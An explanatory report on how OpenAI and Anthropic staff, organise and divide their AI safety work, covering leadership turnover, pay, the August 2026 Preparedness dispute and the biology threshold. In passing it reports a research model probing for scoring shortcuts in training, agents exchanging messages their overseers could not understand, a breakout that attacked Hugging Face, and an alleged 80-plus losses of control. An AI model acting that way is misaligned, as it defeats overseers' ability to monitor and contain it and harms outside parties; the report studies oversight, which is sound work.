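|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Vice-president of research and safety | Mia Glaese | Mark Chen, chief research officer | WIRED (holder) and *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* (manager), July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Head of safety systems, later "head of safety" | Saachi Jain | Mia Glaese | WIRED, July 2026; ETV Bharat, August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Head of Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro from February; reportedly on other work since the summer | not stated | The Decoder, February 2026; Adnkronos, August 2026 |
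| OpenAI | Research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement | not named | Saachi Jain | ETV Bharat, August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Head of Responsible Scaling | not checked | not checked | Anthropic, undated advertisement |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | not checked | not checked | not checked | – |

The reshuffle also affected the alignment teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation in August. The reporting lines in the table may therefore have been less settled than they look.

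### Three ways to divide the scope

A company has to divide safety work among several leads because no one lead can handle every risk from every model. In 2023, OpenAI divided its teams roughly by how far off the risk was. Safety Systems worked on deploying the best existing models safely. Preparedness, then new, was to track severe dangers from increasingly capable models, and Superalignment focused on future AI much smarter than people. This division protects long-term research from launch deadlines, because researchers with a four-year goal don't have to keep fixing the next product.

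Responsibility can become unclear when a distant risk arrives early. Superalignment's premise was that people would be unable to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. In July 2026, the leaders of OpenAI's response did not understand the messages their agents sent one another, though nobody claimed those agents were superintelligent. It is unclear who would have owned that problem under the 2023 scheme. The research model was not for release, so it fell outside Safety Systems' deployment work. It also already existed, whereas Superalignment was planning for future superintelligence. Preparedness would have tracked the model's hacking ability, but not necessarily whether staff could follow what it was doing.

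Long-range teams are also easy to close, since no launch depends on them. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the purpose of Mission Alignment, which OpenAI created in 2024, was to promote the company's stated mission of benefiting all humanity, and that OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams in early 2026. The Next Web describes the team as Superalignment's successor, but that seems to overstate the similarity, since Superalignment's job was to find out how to supervise a machine smarter than its supervisors.

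A company can instead divide the work by risk domain, for example with one lead for biology and chemistry and another for hacking. Each domain needs its own experts and threat models, and a virologist can contribute little to a test of network intrusion. A lead who works in one domain for years should also get better at telling worrying results from merely impressive ones.

Dividing responsibility by domain leaves two kinds of problem without an obvious owner. The first is any risk outside the listed domains. In 2023 OpenAI planned for Preparedness to track persuasion, autonomous replication, and nuclear and radiological threats, as well as biology, chemistry and hacking. The spokesperson's list in August 2026 had cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. That list may not have been complete, but someone worried about mass persuasion could not tell from it whom to approach.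 The second is a flaw in safeguards that every domain uses. A jailbreak that defeats the filter for biology requests may also defeat the one for hacking, and each domain lead has reason to hope that another will make the repair.

The third method follows the stages of a model's life, as OpenAI now does with its reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment. This suits the engineering because each stage relies on different protections. It also covers steps that earlier reviews left out. In 2023 the joint Deployment Safety Board of OpenAI and Microsoft approved the deployment of the most capable models but did not consider earlier steps, such as whether to train them. By September 2026 OpenAI wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue, so training has become a stage with its own requirements.

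Continuity gets lost here. The research model behind the July incident had already probed for shortcuts during training. Whoever ran the training might have seen that as a flaw in the scoring, but it was a warning for whoever was about to give the model a set of hacking tasks. A review between stages can pass on such knowledge, but that model never left the research stage, so it would not have reached the next review. Some properties matter throughout a model's life and need the same owner throughout, such as how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI evaluates this both during training and before deployment.

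Companies can divide responsibility by both domain and stage, as OpenAI has done, with leads for each domain and reviews at each stage. The hacking ability of a model in training then concerns both the cybersecurity lead and whoever reviews the research stage. One may catch a problem the other misses, as long as neither assumes the other is checking.

### The dispute of August 2026

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for areas such as biology and hacking. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) relayed the report and concluded that no single team now had the whole picture. The next day an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the company had strong research leaders in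 three domains, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin now acknowledges in her article that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

Both sides say that senior people are in charge of separate domains, and Constantin notes that OpenAI does not dispute this arrangement. The work also continued. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first OpenAI model to do so.

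OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree on whether these people still form a team. In its statement, OpenAI named three domains and one manager, Jain, but did not identify the domain leads, mention a Head of Preparedness or give staff numbers. If a team needs its own head, a common plan and dedicated staff, the statement does not show that one survived. If several researchers working under the same framework and executive count as a team, both OpenAI's denial and most of the Financial Times report could be accurate. Scandinaro's move fits either definition. His new subject matches the third domain on OpenAI's list, so he may have gone from heading the whole programme to being one of three domain leads.

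Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts", but Constantin found that nobody appeared to have lost a job. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* notes that the decision came days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The timing is awkward for the company, but it is weak evidence of a motive because Chen had already announced the wider reorganisation of safety by 10 July, before the attack began and ten days before OpenAI's staff connected it with their own tests.

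### Risks that cross domains

Domain leads can cover a risk that stays within one domain, but some risks span several. For example, a person might use a model both to steal a laboratory's credentials and to plan the purchase of restricted biological material. The biology lead tests what the model knows about pathogens, and the cybersecurity lead tests whether it can break into well-defended networks. The model could score below the threshold on both tests and still help with a plan that needs only modest ability in each domain. Someone has to write a threat model for the combination, and neither lead would see the need for it from their own tests.

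The Hugging Face breach involved several areas of safety work. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left protections off models with advanced hacking abilities, tested them in an environment they could exploit, and did so without proper oversight. These allegations concern capability testing, containment and monitoring, respectively. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are claims in a lawsuit, and the complaint does not define loss of control. But if the number is anywhere near right, such failures are frequent enough that someone should be permanently responsible for them.

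OpenAI's three domain leads report to Jain, so on paper a risk that combines biology and hacking has a common manager one step up. A breakout also involves the people who run research machines and the people who secure them. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so some disputes between these groups would have to go to her. Disputes with a security team outside her organisation might have to go higher still.

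The older arrangement did not solve this either. OpenAI had a Head of Preparedness from May through July 2026, yet the separate groups of staff who saw the early warnings did not put them together. The advertised duties included building hacking tests but did not mention securing the machines that ran them. They also tied results to launch decisions, and nobody was planning to launch the research model. Still, the Head of Preparedness worked full-time on catastrophic risk across all domains, while Jain has to handle it along with everything else in her department.

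## Who is hired, what they are paid and how long they stay

When OpenAI advertises for people to test its models for catastrophic risks, it asks mainly for engineering experience and does not mention a doctorate. It has offered them base salaries of $310,000 or more. Their leaders have changed often, and no Head of Preparedness has stayed in the post much longer than eight months.

### Qualifications

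OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026), dated 21 January, advertises a job designing and maintaining capability evaluations. Despite the title, OpenAI writes that it is looking for "research engineers". It would accept experience in machine-learning research engineering, monitoring machine-learning systems, building applications on language models, or another technical field relevant to AI risk. Production engineering experience can therefore qualify an applicant, and experience in biology or computer security might too.

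The duties help explain why OpenAI wants engineers. The researcher has to keep old evaluations from going stale or getting worse unnoticed. For example, if an update changes the format of a model's answers and the scoring program can no longer read half of them, the model's score drops without anything crashing, and the model looks safer than it is. Someone who has kept a large software service running will have seen many faults like this, but a doctorate in machine learning may not prepare someone for them.

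Biology is harder to cover. The researcher's evaluations include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the researcher defines the marking schemes and advises on thresholds. Marking an answer about growing a pathogen requires knowing whether the method would work. OpenAI does not require that knowledge of the researcher, and did not require it of the Head of Preparedness, so colleagues or outside specialists have to supply it. OpenAI prefers, but does not require, that the researcher have first-hand red-teaming experience, understand AI's effects on society and communicate well.

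Few of these are strict requirements, because OpenAI lists them under the heading "You might thrive in this role if you". The firm condition in the researcher's advertisement is that applicants must be US citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum, because the work may involve technology under US export controls. This excludes engineers on ordinary work visas. The advertisement for the Head of Preparedness did not include this restriction.

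The team's first two heads had quite different backgrounds. Aleksander Madry, the first, was a professor who had directed MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had been a manager since 2009 and had not contributed code for 11 years. Under Candela, a 2020 Harvard graduate, Tejal Patwardhan, ran the team's daily operations, the newsletter Obsolete reported in April 2025.

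Dylan Scandinaro, who took over the OpenAI post in February 2026, had spent about nine months on Anthropic's technical staff. Before that he was a product manager at Google DeepMind for more than two and a half years, working on synthetic training data for its Gemini models, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. OpenAI's choices fit the advertisement for the post, which put experience of leading technical work across teams above any one scientific speciality.

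### Pay

OpenAI advertised the Head of Preparedness post in December 2025 at a base salary of $555,000 plus equity. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, called the pay "eye-watering". It looks less unusual compared with the $310,000 to $460,000 plus equity that OpenAI offered a preparedness researcher a month later. The head, who is responsible for the whole programme, would get 21% more base pay than a researcher at the top of that range and 79% more than one at the bottom.

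Base salary may be the smaller part of the package. OpenAI does not give the size of the equity grant in either advertisement, but in August 2026 ETV Bharat reported that the company had recently bought back nearly $7 billion of its shares at a valuation of $852 billion. Two people on the same salary could earn very different amounts, depending on how many shares they received and when.

These figures do not show whether OpenAI pays safety staff more or less than capability researchers or policy staff. A fair comparison would need to include equity and use jobs of similar seniority advertised at about the same time.

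OpenAI advertised the Head of Preparedness post as "at-will", so it can end the employment without showing cause. It also reserves the right to change base pay in response to individual performance, company results or market conditions. Such terms are common in the United States, but they mean that a large advertised salary gives a safety lead little protection if they fall out with the people they advise.

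### How many people do this work

The most widely quoted estimate of safety staffing comes from a March 2026 newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had declined to give staff numbers, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to count staff from public sources. Mint's version of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives the result as 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

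Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people who align models with human values, keep them secure or prevent harm to users' mental health, which is a broader group than technical safety engineers. The firm also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties. Bounty participants are usually outsiders paid for each flaw they find, so they seem unlikely to count as full-time staff.

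The method can also miss people, such as an engineer who builds classifiers but describes herself online only as a software engineer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the numbers were too low, although none offered a better one. Mint quotes Anthropic as saying that the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI. The companies may well be right, but even if Glass.ai found only one in three of these people, the true share would still be about 10%.

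*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the whole field, including non-profits and universities, has 604 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety (two half-time staff count as one) and about 500 more in non-technical work. An older model by the same author had predicted 484. The author inferred the size of some companies' teams from their research agendas and published output, and tried to include only teams working full-time on technical safety. Readers have suggested that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are too low.

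Glass.ai's count of 373 covers more kinds of work than these 604 and measures people rather than full-time equivalents, so the difference of about 230 is not the number of people who work elsewhere. For example, an engineer who builds product filters but publishes nothing might be in Glass.ai's total but not in the 604.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) four months later that about 16 people remained of some 30 who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. The estimate shows how many of that group stayed, not the group's share of OpenAI's workforce, and it leaves out people who made the company's existing products safer. Kokotajlo knew the group from the inside, but he had left by the time he made the estimate.

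Another approach is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected the titles of the companies' research outputs, used a language model to judge the probability that each concerned safety, and rounded each probability to yes or no. It then estimated how the share of safety research changed over time at each company. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because an entry in an index of papers is different from a post on a company's front page.

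Publications are an even less direct guide to staffing. Companies have commercial reasons to keep new training methods secret and good reasons to publicise safety results, so safety may make up a much larger share of their publications than of their researchers' work. Counting publications also misses nearly all containment engineers, because building a secure test environment rarely leads to a paper.

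Safety's share of staff can also fall while the safety teams are expanding, if other departments grow faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that sales and related jobs rose over a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. If a company with 100 safety staff among 1,000 employees doubled its safety staff while growing to 2,500 employees, mostly by hiring salespeople, the safety share would fall from 10% to 8%. Comparing safety staff with technical staff may better reflect the company's priorities, and comparing them with the number of models they have to test may better reflect their workload.

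Some jobs are hard to classify. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* describes an OpenAI advertisement from summer 2026 for a "strategic narrative and impact lead", who would help the public and senior leaders understand the company's safety efforts. A search for "safety" in job descriptions would include this role, although it involves no testing or building, and would miss outside testers. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give staff from METR, who are not on its payroll, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools.

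### Moving engineers from other work

In August 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The safety share depends heavily on whether that work counts as safety. If it does, Glass.ai's count of 119 rises to about 269, and the share more than doubles because the engineers were already part of Anthropic's headcount. If Anthropic had 4,000 employees, for example, the share would rise from 3.0% to 6.7%.

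That sum is rough, because the 119 dates from March and Glass.ai already included some people who keep AI tools secure. Under the narrower definition of technical safety engineering, only those of the 150 who contain or monitor models would count. Adding content moderators would raise the share again, so a company could report a higher share by choosing a broader definition.

Product engineers can be reassigned to safety work within days, and they already know the company's code and have access to its systems. OpenAI needed about two months to fill the Head of Preparedness post, and an outside hire then has to learn the company's code and systems. Many product engineers would also be plausible candidates for the preparedness researcher's job, since OpenAI's listed qualifications include experience of monitoring machine-learning systems or building applications on language models.

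Reassigned engineers are less prepared to decide what to look for. A product engineer could keep a biology evaluation running from the first week, but would not know whether its questions cover the steps where most amateurs fail. Reassignment therefore suits work in which someone else has already defined the problem, such as closing known gaps in network isolation. It is also easy to reverse. The teams that lost engineers still have products to ship and will want those engineers back, so the number who moved in August is only a guide to how many will still be there a year later.

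OpenAI has often moved people out of safety roles. It reassigned Madry from Preparedness to work on AI reasoning, and Candela left the same post to become what he called an intern on a healthcare applications team. Neither left the company at that point, so a count of resignations would have missed both moves.

### The succession at OpenAI

OpenAI described its Preparedness team for the UK AI Safety Summit at the start of November 2023, although Obsolete dates the team to December. If Madry led it from the start of November until July 2024, he held the post for at least eight months. Candela took over that July and left about eight months later, some three weeks before Obsolete reported the change in mid-April 2025.

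OpenAI did not replace Candela directly. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, under Sandhini Agarwal, had taken over all governance. The next dedicated head, Scandinaro, arrived on 3 February 2026, more than ten months after Candela left. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a Head of Preparedness in July. If the Financial Times is right about when the team was broken up, Scandinaro had moved on by the end of that month. Constantin puts his time in the role at around five months, though the period from his appointment to the end of July is just under six.

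The post of head of safety systems changed hands less often. Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng when she left in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Weng left in November, so Heidecke had held the post for about 20 months when he announced his departure in July 2026.

| Post at OpenAI | Holder | Start | End | Time in post |
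|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | by November 2023 | July 2024 | at least 8 months |
| Head of Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 | late March 2025 | about 8 months |
| Head of Preparedness | no dedicated head | late March 2025 | 3 February 2026 | more than 10 months |
| Head of Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | 3 February 2026 | reportedly end of July 2026 | just under 6 months |
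| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | November 2024 | July 2026 | about 20 months |
| Head of safety systems | Saachi Jain | July 2026, at first as interim | in post in August 2026 | – |

OpenAI went without a dedicated Head of Preparedness for longer than any of the three tenures lasted. During that time it published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, about three weeks after Candela, who had been closely involved in preparing it, moved to another job within the company. Anyone who had to interpret an unclear rule could probably still reach him, but he was no longer responsible for making the rules work.

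OpenAI planned some of the turnover. The Safety Advisory Group's leadership rotates every year, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. A new chair after 12 months therefore shows only that OpenAI is following this rule. Agarwal later left the company, in July 2026, Axios reported.

### Anthropic, and what turnover can show

Anthropic hired Jan Leike in May 2024 to lead a new safety team, weeks after he left OpenAI, according to Improve the News' *Anthropic hires former OpenAI safety lead to head up new team* (2024). He was still leading safety researchers at Anthropic in January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported that month that Andrea Vallone, who had spent three years at OpenAI, had joined the alignment team and was to report to him. Leike had by then been at Anthropic for about 20 months, as long as Heidecke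 led safety systems and more than twice as long as any of OpenAI's heads of preparedness held that post.

Anthropic has lost safety leaders too. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had led its alignment work, joined Anthropic in August 2024 and left for a start-up about six months later. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research, resigned in February 2026, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Leike's longer stay is weak evidence that Anthropic is better at keeping safety leaders. He also runs a research team, which is a different job from preparing a verdict on every new model.

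Short tenures are common among OpenAI's executives in general. The company's chief revenue officer announced her departure in August 2026 after eight months, and Constantin cites a Business Insider count of twelve executives who had left since January. An eight-month tenure for a head of preparedness may therefore reflect conditions at OpenAI as much as conditions in safety work. Separating the two would require comparing safety staff with colleagues of the same rank in research or product teams.

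Kokotajlo estimated that a team of 30 lost 14 people over eight months in 2024. If a fifth of the team normally left each year, it would have lost about 4 in that time. Ordinary turnover would not explain the difference, even if his estimate was too high by several people.

Time in a post also differs from time at the company. David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's safety reports, left in October 2026 after three and a half years there, according to The News International. He was at OpenAI under all three heads of preparedness and during the gap between them. People like him can preserve knowledge of past tests and promises while their leaders change, but they cannot keep everyone informed. One former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI it was hard to tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them.

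Turnover shows how long a leader had to carry out their plans. Someone who spends their first two months learning the systems and leaves after six has four months to hire people, build new evaluations and test them on a real launch. Turnover doesn't show whether the evaluations got worse, because a team may work well under an interim manager or badly under one who has been there for years. It also doesn't show why people left. They may resign in protest, for money, because of illness or because they have a better idea, or they may be dismissed, as three safety researchers at OpenAI were in autumn 2026.

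Some people who leave later return, so counts of departures can overstate permanent losses. Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on how AI could transform the economy. On 19 October he announced his return, writing that his departure had become "more of a sabbatical", according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). He is to work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, on the pace of AI progress and what it should mean for OpenAI's strategy.

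## How the work differs from policy and governance roles

Policy and governance staff at a frontier developer write the rules that models and colleagues must follow, check whether people follow them, and explain the results to outsiders. Engineers change the model or measure what it can do. Newspapers and job boards call both kinds of work "safety". In autumn 2026, two newspapers misidentified a law graduate who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports as the head of its whole safety department.

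### Five roles that outsiders confuse

Framework staff write and maintain the company's safety framework. Anthropic advertised one such post, *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, in January 2026. The program manager gathers information from across the company, helps the security, alignment and safeguards teams set goals, checks whether they are on track, and helps improve the policy. Anthropic wants a "pragmatic generalist" who writes quickly and clearly and has, or can soon develop, a deep understanding of catastrophic risks. The advertisement asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and does not mention programming.

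Anthropic offered $190,000 to $285,000 a year. The top of that range is $25,000 below the lowest base salary in OpenAI's January advertisement for a preparedness researcher. This is weak evidence of how the industry values the two kinds of work, because the advertisements come from different companies and neither gives the size of the equity grant.

Anthropic also wants the programme manager to balance reducing catastrophic risks against staying at the frontier of AI development. If an engineer reports that a filter misses 5% of attacks, framework staff have to help decide whether that is good enough, knowing how much a delay would hurt the company.

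Other staff set the rules for how a model should behave and what customers may do with it. At OpenAI the main document on behaviour is the Model Spec, and separate policies cover use. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under its Preparedness Framework because it did not meet the criteria for inclusion. OpenAI now handles persuasion through the Model Spec, bans on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Even if engineers find that a model is highly persuasive, that result therefore no longer triggers the framework's extra safeguards.

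Legal and compliance staff work out what laws and contracts require and keep the records that show whether the company has complied. Government affairs staff deal with legislators and officials. OpenAI, for example, has supported state bills in Florida and California on content provenance, meaning records of where a piece of media came from. These staff need engineers to tell them whether a proposed rule is technically possible. At Anthropic, the programme manager advises the policy team on regulation concerning safety frameworks.

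The last group arranges outside assessments. They choose the assessors and agree on the assessors' access, how long they have and what they may publish. Those terms affect the findings. For example, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and could say little about which managers had missed the earlier warnings. Engineers do part of this work too, as the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak did when he was METR's main technical contact.

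### Five points of comparison

The table gives the usual pattern. Companies divide the work differently, and one person may hold two of these roles.

| Work | What it produces | What counts as evidence | Whom it answers to | Deadlines | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety engineering | Tests, filters, monitors, retrained models | Measurements of a model or safeguard | Technical managers | Training runs and launches | A missed ability, a jailbreak, an escape |
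| Safety framework | Thresholds, required safeguards, revisions | Threat models, test reports, checks on what staff did | Senior leadership, sometimes the board | Review dates, and the arrival of a model near a threshold | A breach, or a rule that nobody can test |
| Rules for behaviour and use | Instructions for models, customers and reviewers | Hard cases, complaints, expert advice | Product or safety managers | Launches and public events such as elections | Reviewers disagree, or the rules permit a harm |
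| Legal and compliance | Legal advice, filings, records | Statutes, contracts, documents | Chief lawyer; regulators and courts from outside | Dates fixed by law | A fine, a lawsuit, a false public statement |
| Government affairs | Briefings, comments on bills | Technical and political arguments | Head of policy | Legislative calendars | An unworkable law, or officials who stop trusting the company |
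| Outside assessments | Agreements, access, published findings | Whether assessors could test what mattered | Safety or policy managers | Early enough to affect a decision | Assessors see the wrong version, or arrive too late |

An engineering failure often leaves traces, such as an alarm or a log of forbidden internet access, while a badly drafted rule can go unnoticed for years because everybody complies with it. If a framework required tests only before public release, for example, staff could follow it perfectly while a dangerous model ran inside the company for months. OpenAI's framework, as written, avoids this gap because it also covers agents deployed only internally if they substantially advance the capability frontier. No test of a model would have exposed the gap, so somebody had to think of it when drafting the framework.

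Framework staff may be closer to senior leadership than engineers are but have less control over the work. In 2024, Anthropic advertised for a risk manager to help the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, brief executives and the board. The company wanted someone able to "influence without authority". An engineer who finds a weak filter can often start repairing it the same day, while the risk manager has to persuade someone else to do it.

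### A working test and where it fails

Most of these jobs can be classified by whether the person changes the system or the rule it must meet. An engineer who retrains a model to refuse weapons requests is changing the system, while a programme manager who proposes that the company also test for a new kind of weapon is changing the rule. This distinction doesn't depend on title or department, which is useful because a "safety lead" could do either kind of work.

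The distinction between technical and policy work is unclear for a team that does both. In 2024 Anthropic's *Generalist, Responsible Scaling Team* listed three areas of work for one new team: designing and running evaluations, developing and rolling out safeguards, and providing "independent oversight and assurance" that the company was keeping its commitments. Anthropic also wanted the team to use what it learned in practice to improve the policy. A member might therefore change both the system and the policy, and close colleagues would have to check both changes.

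By January 2026 Anthropic no longer listed running evaluations among the policy team's own tasks. Instead, the programme manager would "build relationships" with the company's experts on capability evaluations, and the team would work with the security, alignment and safeguards teams to reduce risks. Anthropic may have separated evaluations from policy work as it grew, but two advertisements are weak evidence of a reorganisation.

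Policy and engineering work also overlap when engineers use written rules in training. OpenAI's safety department has worked on reward systems that give a model a higher score for following written rules. Someone who rewrites a sentence of such a rule can change how the next model behaves without changing any code. Conversely, an engineer who sets the danger threshold on a biology test at 60% rather than 70% makes the framework's rule stricter in practice without changing its wording.

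Some people change neither the system nor the rule. Anthropic's risk manager was to run "fire drills" to find weaknesses in the company's procedures. If a drill shows that nobody answers the escalation line at night, the company needs a new on-call schedule, but the model and the policy can stay the same. People who write public safety reports are also hard to classify, since they describe the system and the rule for readers who control neither.

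### The biology threshold, from wording to verdict

Several people or teams work with OpenAI's biology threshold before it affects a model. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices "meaningful" help, which OpenAI judges by comparing the model with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, which may include a biology student but excludes a complete beginner.

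David Robinson led the drafting of the framework's current version, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026). Others also helped decide its content. The Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models on which the thresholds are based, and OpenAI consults outside specialists when it assesses the risks.

The choice of 2021 as a baseline shows how much a drafter's wording can matter. If each of five successive models makes a novice 15% more likely to succeed than the model before it, no model looks alarming next to its predecessor, but the fifth roughly doubles the novice's chances relative to 2021 (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). Engineers can detect this gradual increase with a fixed baseline, but the comparison is hard to run. A comparison group in 2026 would have to work without any tool that appeared in the past five years, and many ordinary search engines now include AI answers.

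Evaluation engineers then have to turn the sentence into tests. They measure abilities that should track the ability to make a weapon, since they cannot ask volunteers to make one. OpenAI's tests, which specialists in the field develop, cover five stages, from the initial idea and acquiring materials to release, and include questions on laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI prioritizes biology over chemistry because the potential harm is greater, and uses the biology results as the indicator for both.

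For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative threshold", the score at which a model may have reached the capability threshold. The framework does not specify these scores, so people closer to the tests have to choose them. Setting the score beforehand matters because anyone who sees a result of 62% while a launch is waiting has an incentive to set the threshold at 65%.

A test result can be inconclusive even when the threshold is well chosen. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model answers 58 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a fair sample of the subject, the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 68%. Adding questions would narrow that range but would not show whether a good score means that a novice could do the work in a lab.

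The evaluation staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with any context needed to interpret them, and the Safety Advisory Group decides what they mean. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which can include attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous answers, laboratory studies and tests by outsiders. If the model scores below the mark, the group may conclude that it is not High but does not have to. The group is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, and can ask independent specialists for an opinion.

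When the group judges whether the safeguards are adequate, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. Tests of OpenAI's own model cannot measure that risk, so someone has to follow what competitors have released and what protections they use. That work is closer to policy research than to engineering.

### What a trial with 153 novices left open

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the kind of evidence a deep dive might seek. In their randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and others with only the internet. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were nearly equal in size, these percentages represent four and five people respectively.

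The models may still have helped. In a later estimate from the same trial, which covered success on a typical task rather than the whole sequence, people with AI help did about 1.4 times as well, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from the models making novices a quarter less successful to making them more than twice as successful.

A larger trial would help, but it would take longer. Researchers would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10% at the usual standard of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues had 153 participants in total. The developer would probably have replaced the model by the time anyone had recruited, trained and supervised more than 800 novices in a laboratory.

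The trial was also designed around a slightly different question from OpenAI's. Its comparison group used the internet of 2025, while OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Completing laboratory tasks is also only part of creating a threat, which requires materials, planning and a means of release. Engineers can list these differences for the Safety Advisory Group but cannot correct for them by calculation.

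Suppose the evidence for a new model were the same. One member of the group might say the model is not High because the trial found no significant benefit. Another might answer that the company should apply the safeguards anyway because the trial could not exclude a doubling. They agree about the data but disagree about who carries the burden of proof, which is a question for the people who write the rule. OpenAI has sometimes taken the cautious side, as it did with Astra's hacking ability in August 2026.

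They might also disagree about the word "meaningful". If ten people a year try to create a biological weapon and each has a 1% chance of success, multiplying that chance by 1.4 adds one success every 25 years on average. Whether this is a meaningful increase depends on how many people an attack would kill and how much risk society should accept in return for the model's benefits. A perfect trial would make the 1.4 more certain but would not settle whether the increase is meaningful.

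### System cards as joint work

A system card combines the two kinds of work. According to QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, OpenAI's cards are typically dozens of pages long. They cover how the company trained the model, which tests it ran, what the model could do in high-risk fields, which safeguards are in place and what risk remains. The team responsible for them belongs to the Trustworthy AI group in the Safety Systems department and also produces research posts and public governance documents.

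Engineers supply the measurements and explain their limits. The writers have to turn these into claims that outsiders can understand and the company can defend. OpenAI also promises in its framework to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, which the writers can only get from the people who took part. The company reserves the right to shorten or withhold details to protect safety or intellectual property, so someone has to judge whether a withheld detail would have helped an attacker or only embarrassed the company.

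A card can mislead even when it reports a score accurately. If some of the tasks in a hacking test are impossible, as may be true of ExploitGym, the score can make the model look weaker than it is. The engineer may consider the flaw too obvious to mention, and the writer may not know to ask. The best protection is for the writer to understand the test well enough to ask awkward questions, and for the engineer to read the final wording as well as the table of results.

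QbitAI reports that OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra in its card as the company's safest model so far. OpenAI had also placed Astra at the Critical level for hacking. Both statements can be true, since "safest" may refer to how the model behaves with its safeguards on, while "Critical" refers to what it can do. Readers who see only the first statement could think the model's abilities are less dangerous than those of its predecessors.

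### David Robinson's post and his argument

Robinson's title at OpenAI was Safety Transparency Lead. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* uses that title, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) says he had led transparency work on the safety team. Other outlets overstated his role. Asianet Newsable called him OpenAI's "safety lead", and the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) called him head of the safety department.

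Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* describes him as leader of the Safety Systems team but also lists Johannes Heidecke as that department's head. Saachi Jain succeeded Heidecke, so Robinson almost certainly did not lead the whole department. His career, as Mint describes it, explains the confusion. He studied philosophy and law, taught law and advised the White House science office before joining OpenAI in 2023 as head of policy planning. He moved into Safety Systems in 2024, so he was doing work close to policy inside a technical department.

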